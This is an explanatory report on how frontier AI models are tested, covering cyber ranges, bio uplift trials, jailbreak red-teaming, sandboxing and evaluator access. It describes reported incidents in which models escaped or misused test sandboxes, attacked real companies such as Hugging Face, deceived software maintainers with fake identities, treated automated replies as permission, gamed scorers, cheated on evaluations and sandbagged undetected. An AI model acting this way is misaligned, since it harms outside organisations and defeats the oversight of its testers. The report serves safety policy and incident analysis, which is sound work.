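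UK AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had much stronger security, and UK AISI had not built in a route through it. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

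That prediction was wrong. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) covers tests of both Astra models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

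Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. A mistake in setting up the network let the models reach internal systems more easily than UK AISI had intended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the institute had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the improvement from one model to the next looks real. How the Astra models would do against a real company with a good security team is much less certain.

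A test without a planted route is more realistic, but its failures are harder to interpret. When a model fails on The Last Ones, testers know that it missed a route that exists. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, which has no planted route, the reason might have been that the network had no route to find.

Some private testers have the model attack real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks in which the targets are current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weakness. If the model succeeds, it may have found a flaw that affects real customers, which the testers then have to report to the manufacturer.

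### Running the attempts

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the instructions were unclear, a tool was missing or the testers stopped too early. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. If testers do it badly, they may report that a model is safe when a more patient user could get it to do much more.

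Results depend heavily on the budget, which testers usually measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The institute's work with Irregular also showed that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

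UK AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrower tasks so that it can compare new models with older ones. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Each of the six would take a human expert more than eight hours. When the institute removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. A score therefore depends on the token limit as well as the model. It also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps.

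Testers can compare tasks of different kinds by how long they take people. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the 2.5 million token limit. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted. They did so well on the longest tasks that the institute could no longer measure their limits very precisely.

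### Grading the results

Hacking tests are fairly easy to grade because the model either produces the hidden text or does not. Open-ended answers need judgement, so testers can ask human experts to grade them, which is slow, or use another AI model, which is fast but may be unreliable. UK AISI has developed a statistical method for checking how far it can trust these automatic graders.

Testers also read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did during an attempt, to check whether it solved the problem in the intended way. A model that happened to find a file containing the answer would get full marks without breaking into anything. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A transcript can also show that a model failed because the test environment was broken.

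Nobody could read all of this material, because the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy alone used 73.1 million tokens. UK AISI has built software that helps its staff find the parts of a transcript worth a closer look, but the staff can still miss things. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when the company's own testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

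### Testing biological and chemical risks safely

Testers assess a model on parts of the knowledge and skill that someone making a biological weapon would need, because they cannot make a dangerous pathogen to see whether the model's help works. They use harmless substitutes where they can.

The cheapest method is to ask a model hundreds of questions about biology or chemistry and score the answers automatically. Testers can put the same questions to scientists for comparison. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, said in December 2025 that leading models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). But laboratory work also takes practical skill, so someone who knows the right answer may still fail at an experiment.

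Tests graded by experts can be closer to real work. Testers ask the model to plan a harmless experiment or work out why one has failed, and specialists judge whether the advice is correct and complete enough for a beginner to use. The specialists don't have to carry out the procedure.

Specialists can also help test the safeguards. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and run software for its user, it recruited 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. They submitted 110 attempts to get around the product's protections, and 16 of the attempts exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's engineers used the findings to fix problems before the launch.

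The most direct method is a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves what people can do. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into groups and give only some groups access to AI. Everyone attempts the same safe tasks under supervision. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' results is probably due to the AI and not to the volunteers' backgrounds.

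In a randomised laboratory trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people and five people. There was no sign that AI helped novices finish the core tasks, but so few people succeeded in either group that a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

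This result seems to conflict with DSIT's claim that AI was already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. Both could be true, since a model may help people with single procedures without enabling them to complete a long series. The trial is the better evidence on whether novices can finish a complex project, but it applies only to the models its volunteers used. Trials like this take months to run and analyse, so testers cannot fit one into a 30-day review. For a new model, they have to rely on question sets and expert grading, and use older trials to judge what its scores might mean in a laboratory.

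### Watching what a model does unasked

In its propensity test of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave the model a legitimate task, completing a cybersecurity evaluation, and watched whether it would attack systems outside the exercise. The institute looked particularly for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. AI systems had carried out such attacks on real targets in earlier incidents.

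For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI kept the test safe by using Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the entire scenario. Astra could appear to publish malicious code on the internet, but the internet was only text written by another model. UK AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

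Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

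Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relied on its AI agents to ask before doing something risky would need to have a person there to answer.

These results seem to contradict OpenAI's own tests. The OpenAI system card describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The difference may come from the situations each group of testers chose. Most coding work gives a model no reason to attack anyone, but in UK AISI's scenarios the model was assigned to attack and had to recognise where to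 stop.

Skill could also affect the comparison, because Astra's 29.2% rate counts only completed attacks. A model that was just as willing to break the rules but less capable would fail more often and have a lower rate.

UK AISI thought the main limitation was that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, it still thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, though OpenAI's standard safeguards should block them. The earlier incidents had also shown the testers what to look for. UK AISI said that finding kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier model had shown remained an "urgent and open technical question".

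### Attacking the safeguards, fixing them and trying again

A safeguard test has to allow for persistent attackers. If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the model will withstand 100 in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers can do better by learning from each refusal. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, automated attackers adjusted their approach as the conversation went on, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt.

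The most valuable thing an attacker can find is a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. UK AISI began searching for these in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff repeatedly attacked prototypes, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The two teams met roughly once a week.

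OpenAI gave the testers several advantages that criminals would not have. The testers could see details of how the safeguards worked and read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations, and OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. These advantages helped the testers find flaws faster, but some of their attacks would have been much harder for an outsider to discover.

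UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI. Some were mistakes in the product's setup that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. OpenAI made engineering changes in response to some reports, corrected how it enforced its policies in response to others, and further trained some of its classifiers. By the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker.

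In July 2025, CAISI examined whether an outsider could take control of ChatGPT Agent while someone else was using it. It found two previously unknown security flaws. Its experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past the product's protections about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

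CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product worked, but it carried out these attacks on the released version. The flaws could therefore have affected real users, although OpenAI did not report that anyone had exploited them.

Anthropic also worked with both institutes and published its own account that September. NIST said the two companies' accounts described concrete security improvements from the tests. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

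Developers can reuse what testers find. OpenAI ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds against Astra to check that they no longer worked, a practice software engineers call regression testing. This protects against old attacks but cannot rule out new ones.

The time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, which DSIT described as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the institute could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested, and that protection varied widely between companies. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search too, the hours of work it takes experts will not slow them down much.

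A dangerous ability is harder to deal with than a flaw in the safeguards. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent's vulnerabilities in a day, but it could not easily remove Astra's skill at hacking without making the model worse at legitimate security work, so the company relied on stronger safeguards and closer monitoring.

### Publishing the results

Developers usually see the results well before the public does, as Anthropic did with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI published its propensity test of GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the model's launch. Its report on Zero Energy came out about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

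The delay gives developers time to fix problems before attackers can read about them. But customers and organisations that might be attacked also learn what a model can do after other people have started using it. When UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market.

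Developers publish their own account of the testing in model cards, which OpenAI calls system cards, and sometimes revise them. OpenAI published Astra's card on launch day. Six days later it added more about the limitations of its alignment tests, including a warning that finding no failures in the tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test incorrectly.

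## What is the sandbox, and why has it failed?

A sandbox confines a model's actions to a set of isolated computers and, if the model is unreleased, also keeps outsiders from accessing it. In 2026, sandboxes repeatedly failed to confine models' actions. Models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI acted on the open internet, and some broke into the systems of companies unconnected to the tests. Anthropic's and Meta's models used internet connections left open by mistake, while UK AISI's used one it had provided deliberately. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by getting past working controls.

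### How a sandbox works

A language model produces only text, and its scaffold carries out the commands in that text. Testers can therefore run the commands inside a sandbox and the model outside it.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set of free tools that work this way. Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, stays outside the sandbox. When the model outputs a request to run a program, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox, where nothing runs unless Inspect starts it.

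The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox. The simplest uses Docker, a common program for running software in containers, which are sealed-off sections of a computer. The second uses Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers and can imitate more complex systems. For high-risk tests, the toolkit uses Proxmox to run virtual machines, which each behave like a complete computer. Containers share the core of their host's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which adds another barrier.

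Testers then decide how strict to be about three things: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the model can reach over a network. A model that only has to write and run a short program doesn't need a network, but one that has to attack a simulated company does, and that network should connect only to the simulated company.

The passwords and access keys inside a sandbox also need limits, because a model that finds one that works elsewhere may be able to get out. Testers need a log of what the model does so they can explain an escape afterwards. A log read too late can't prevent one, so they also need a monitor that checks the model's actions as they happen and a way to stop the run.

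UK AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests models, adopt its sandboxing tools. Sharing them saves each organisation from building its own, though a flaw in a shared tool could affect several testers at once.

The sandbox needs testing too. In March 2026, UK AISI described SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether a model can break out of a container. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

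A sandbox can also reveal information to a model that stays inside it. UK AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, blocked nearly all outside network access and asked the agent to find out where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the full name of the person running it and worked out a timeline of the institute's research. Some of the clues were in the network settings. A model that can learn this much may also realise that it is being tested.

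### Keeping outsiders away from the model

Rival companies and foreign intelligence services would like to obtain an unreleased frontier model. The developer can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the trained parameters on its own machines and letting testers use the model over a network. The testers still have to protect their access keys, but they never hold anything that would let a thief copy the model.

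Reviews under the August 2026 framework appear to use tighter controls. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had access. The public accounts do not specify who runs these environments or how a developer can check that they are secure.

Access logs mainly protect against insiders. If a model leaks, investigators can see who had opened it, and people who know that may be less tempted to copy it. The logs do not block anyone with access from making a copy.

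A model that escapes the sandbox may also make it easier for outsiders to get in. During the OpenAI incident in July 2026, agents changed the company's cloud network in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

### Why testers leave openings

A computer with no connection to anything else would be the safest place to test a model, but it would not reflect real-world conditions, where human hackers download tools and look up documentation. A model that cannot do either may seem less capable than it is, and testers could then approve weaker safeguards than it needs.

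UK AISI built its toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some let a model run code safely but gave it no access to the internet or a file system. The institute also found it hard to predict which tools a model would need for a long task.

OpenAI's agents often needed to install software, so as a compromise the company gave them Artifactory, a JFrog product that served as an internal store of software packages. Agents could get packages from the store without contacting public websites themselves. But the store needed its own internet connection to fetch the packages, so an agent that could exploit the store still had a route to the internet.

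Realism inside the sandbox creates a different problem. Testers make their fictional companies convincing so that the results will apply to real ones. A real company's network may then look no different from the exercise to a model that strays onto it. Safeguards are usually off in cyber capability tests, so a model that mistakes the network for part of the exercise can do real damage.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

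OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but many of them used the same credentials for the package store. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training started leaving one another notes there on 12 May. By 26 May they had used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to a cyber evaluation in which agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store, so the company rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not realise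 how important the message board was.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July by exploiting a flaw that OpenAI did not know about, and they set up a new message board the same day. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

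OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and copied four private code repositories.

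OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were more interested in learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports part of that explanation. Most of the agents already had the right answer but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

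Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's systems led to another investigation, and on 20 July staff found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in. By then, agents had also taken full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

OpenAI and its critics emphasised different failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on alerts the company had missed or not acted on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) made the same criticism in its title. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that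 the models did not behave as intended.

OpenAI also called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by an unusual combination of events. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because agents created a message board and reached the internet both before and after the company rebuilt the store. In its own analysis, OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack had increasingly probed its surroundings during training, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had a model inclined to look for a way out of the sandbox.

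OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package store from its research sandboxes and locked away the model that had driven the attack. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so if a model defeats one layer, the other should still contain it.

OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made that estimate after studying the incident in detail, so the estimate is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of escape.

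### Open connections at Irregular

Anthropic started searching its own test records two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Irregular, the private testing firm that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said neither had known the models could reach the internet.

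In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

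In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic's models "broke out" of the test environment, but Anthropic said they had left through an open path without deliberately trying to escape. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

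In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence after its researchers reran parts of the incidents with different evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but otherwise behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

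Anthropic still believes that sealed sandboxes would have prevented the incidents, and it is probably right. But the open connection explains only how the models reached real companies, not why some of them kept attacking after seeing strong evidence that the companies were real.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

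A letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office criticized the delay in finding these cases. It said that the earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident makes the criticism stronger, because Anthropic did not discover it until August.

Anthropic paused cyber evaluations while it made changes. It built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk internal tests into stronger sandboxes. A review of recent internal tests found other mistakes in the company's sandbox setup. Models had used some of them, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

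Anthropic then checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A record of network traffic shows whether data left the sandbox, regardless of the model's reasoning.

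In a similar case, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a cyber test at Irregular, broke into an unnamed company's systems and made unauthorised changes, according to a report by The Information that Nolan summarised in early August. Irregular said the cause was the same type of misconfiguration as in Anthropic's tests, and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

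That distinction helps in deciding what to repair, because closing an open connection is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a barrier, but it made no difference to the company whose systems the model changed. The two cases also show that when developers share a contractor, one kind of mistake can affect tests for several of them.

### UK AISI's open internet tests

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its research systems while the institute was running a cyber evaluation on several models. The institute reviewed 122 runs and found that in 10 of them, or about 8%, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions it counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

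The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintained real software projects. They also sent deceptive emails. According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quoted, the attempts failed and the institute knew of no harm outside the test.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the models' cyber safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. The network controls worked as designed, and the agents did not have to bypass any controls to reach their targets.

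The institute called this "unsanctioned" behaviour. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher did not want. His term puts more of the blame on the instructions. Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but they did not fully restrain GPT-6 Astra in UK AISI's later simulations.

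UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It ended the tests and isolated the affected systems. Later that day, it cut off all its users' access to the models involved. It also informed the NCSC. The institute has since started building new network controls and live monitoring. According to Nolan, its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

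### What should testers have to do?

The most detailed public rules for sandboxes come from a developer, Anthropic. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow them. Sandboxes should have no internet access by default, with a connection only to the model, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. Before the real test, they should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report how it escaped.

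Every prompt should list the systems that the model may attack and the actions it may take. Anthropic wants testers to write the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The prompts in the Irregular tests instead stated that the model had no internet access. Because this was false, the model had to decide whether to rely on the prompt or on what it observed.

Testers should also make sure that a task is possible in principle, because agents that cannot complete a task as intended often look for another way to succeed. OpenAI's experience with ExploitGym supports this rule. But the rule is difficult to apply to tests without a planted solution, such as UK AISI's Zero Energy.

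#### Independent checks

Under Anthropic's rules, the testers check their own sandboxes. That might not have prevented the incidents at Irregular, because both companies believed the models had no internet access. Someone who had not helped set up the tests could have found the problem in seconds by trying to open a public website from inside the sandbox.

The people checking a sandbox also need to ask whether any outside access it allows is justified. On 7 July, three weeks before its own incident, UK AISI published a case study describing how it had used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search is worthwhile, but it might not have flagged internet access that the institute had provided deliberately.

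Even a well-checked sandbox may not contain a capable enough model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee their agents would stay inside test environments, and reported that researchers believed better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. For the most capable models, a standard should therefore require evidence about how the model behaves when it finds a way out, as well as evidence about the sandbox.

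#### Monitoring during the run

UK AISI's staff noticed its problem on 28 July, three days after it began. Almost eight weeks passed between OpenAI's agents first getting onto the internet through the package store and the company connecting them to Hugging Face. Anthropic took months to find its cases. UK AISI's faster discovery probably limited the damage, although its agents' attempts had failed anyway.

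Detecting a problem does little good if nobody stops the test. OpenAI's staff had a relevant alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. A standard could require an evaluation to stop automatically when the model reaches a forbidden system, and to stay off until someone has explained what happened. False alarms would interrupt some useful tests, but restarting an evaluation takes much less work than investigating a break-in at another company.

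#### Reporting incidents

The public learned about most of these cases because the organisations responsible chose to disclose them. OpenAI's case became public sooner because Hugging Face reported the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. The database can help people compare cases, but it can only include those that someone has already found and made public.

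California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, but it does not cover every organisation that runs a sandbox. A useful reporting rule would also apply to contractors and require them to tell other customers quickly when they find a mistake that might affect several tests.

The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. METR suggested that a smaller investigation could quickly establish the basic facts before a longer one. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

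#### Liability

It is unclear who would have to pay if a model under test caused serious damage. In the Irregular cases, the developer supplied a model with reduced safeguards and the contractor supplied a sandbox with an open connection. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it was describing how it reviews mistakes. Legal responsibility would probably depend on the companies' contract and on whether each had taken reasonable care.

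Reasonable care may now require more than it did at the start of 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The Meta and UK AISI cases became public within about a week of Anthropic's. A tester whose sandbox fails today would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. A victim's lawyers could also cite Anthropic's published practices as precautions the tester might have taken.

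If a model escaped a sandbox during a US government review, the June 2026 order would give a company harmed by the escape no basis for a claim against the government. The August 2026 framework may address such claims, but companies outside the scheme have no way to find out whether it does.

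## How much do outside testers get to see?

Most outside testers use an unreleased model over a connection that its developer controls. They can give it tasks and read its answers, and some can also read its reasoning or use a version with fewer safeguards. In January 2026, researchers found no public case of an outside evaluator examining the full internal workings of a closed frontier model. Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as its own employees, and in November OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups narrower access.

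### What each kind of access can reveal

A tester with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot see how the model produced them. This is enough to find abilities the model shows readily, such as writing a working program that exploits a software flaw when asked. Testers learn less when the model fails, because nobody can try every prompt. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and jailbreaks.

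Developers can make black-box access more useful by supplying a helpful-only version of the model, letting testers switch off the classifiers, or showing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a model gives a poor answer to a hard virology question, the chain of thought may show whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it, which might not be clear from the answer alone.

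Grey-box access gives testers a partial view of the model's internal workings and some ability to change it. They may get log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. A tester can use these to calculate how often the model would give a particular dangerous answer. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 attempts, a tester making 100 ordinary attempts has about a 99% chance of missing the answer, but a product with millions of users would probably produce it eventually.

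Testers with grey-box access may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may start helping after this training, which gives testers a better idea of the most it could do. Fine-tuning is especially useful for testing open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can do the same.

White-box access lets testers examine the whole model. They can read and change its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the activations would alter the output, to search for jailbreaks systematically instead of guessing. They can look in the activations for patterns associated with lying and check whether those appear when the model says it can't do something. On open-weight models, where researchers can already do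 all this, white-box methods have found harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed.

Definitions of these access levels vary. Charnock and colleagues count a model's raw scores for each possible next token as grey-box access, while another group's framework, described below, includes them in its lowest level. When a developer says it gave "grey-box access", readers therefore learn little about what testers received unless the developer also lists it.

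Testers can learn a lot from sources other than the model. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, can show whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the developer had told it not to help. Transcripts of the developer's own tests may show that the company tried only weak attacks before calling a safeguard robust. Logs record how safeguards dealt with real misbehaviour, and staff often know about gaps that nobody has written down.

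### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it separately, because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another. More of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. A backdoor may be very hard to find through queries even for a tester who has seen all the training data, and a large file of documents is little use to someone with only a few days to read it. But log-probabilities, for example, partly make up for a short review by giving more precise results from fewer attempts.

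They propose three Access Levels. At Access Level 1, testers get black-box access with the additions described above. They see the system prompt, learn which topics the developer excluded from the training data, and get a fairly full account of the safeguards, but only general statements about the developer's own test results. This level provides only basic assurance and might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

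Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of the safety classifiers. The developer also explains in detail how it ran its own tests and set up the tools the model can use. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for a model significantly more capable than earlier ones.

Access Level 3 adds white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters activate. It might suit a model with a large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test results. The first two levels call for at least 20 business days of testing, and the third calls for more.

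The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the European Union's Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The Code refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each. They accept that others could read the Code differently.

The paper found that evaluators usually had black-box access, limited information that they often could not verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Many reviews therefore fell short of even Access Level 1. In one case, OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was of some use, but METR had to take the company's word for it.

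Some developers had provided parts of Access Level 2, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities for earlier models. None appeared to have told outsiders more about its training data than Access Level 1 requires. Charnock and colleagues concluded that Access Level 2 was "clearly within reach" because existing legal and technical protections could handle most of the risk. They worked from public documents, so they may have missed access that companies gave privately.

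### What an auditor can claim

Testers' access limits the claims they can honestly make. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. The AAL numbers don't correspond to those of the Access Levels, which describe access for evaluating a model. The audits they describe cover the whole company, including its internal models, security and decision-making.

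They want this wider scope because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. The company may be using a riskier model internally that the auditor never saw, or it may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm when it is part of a system that takes many steps by itself. And if someone steals the weights, they can run the model without the public product's safeguards.

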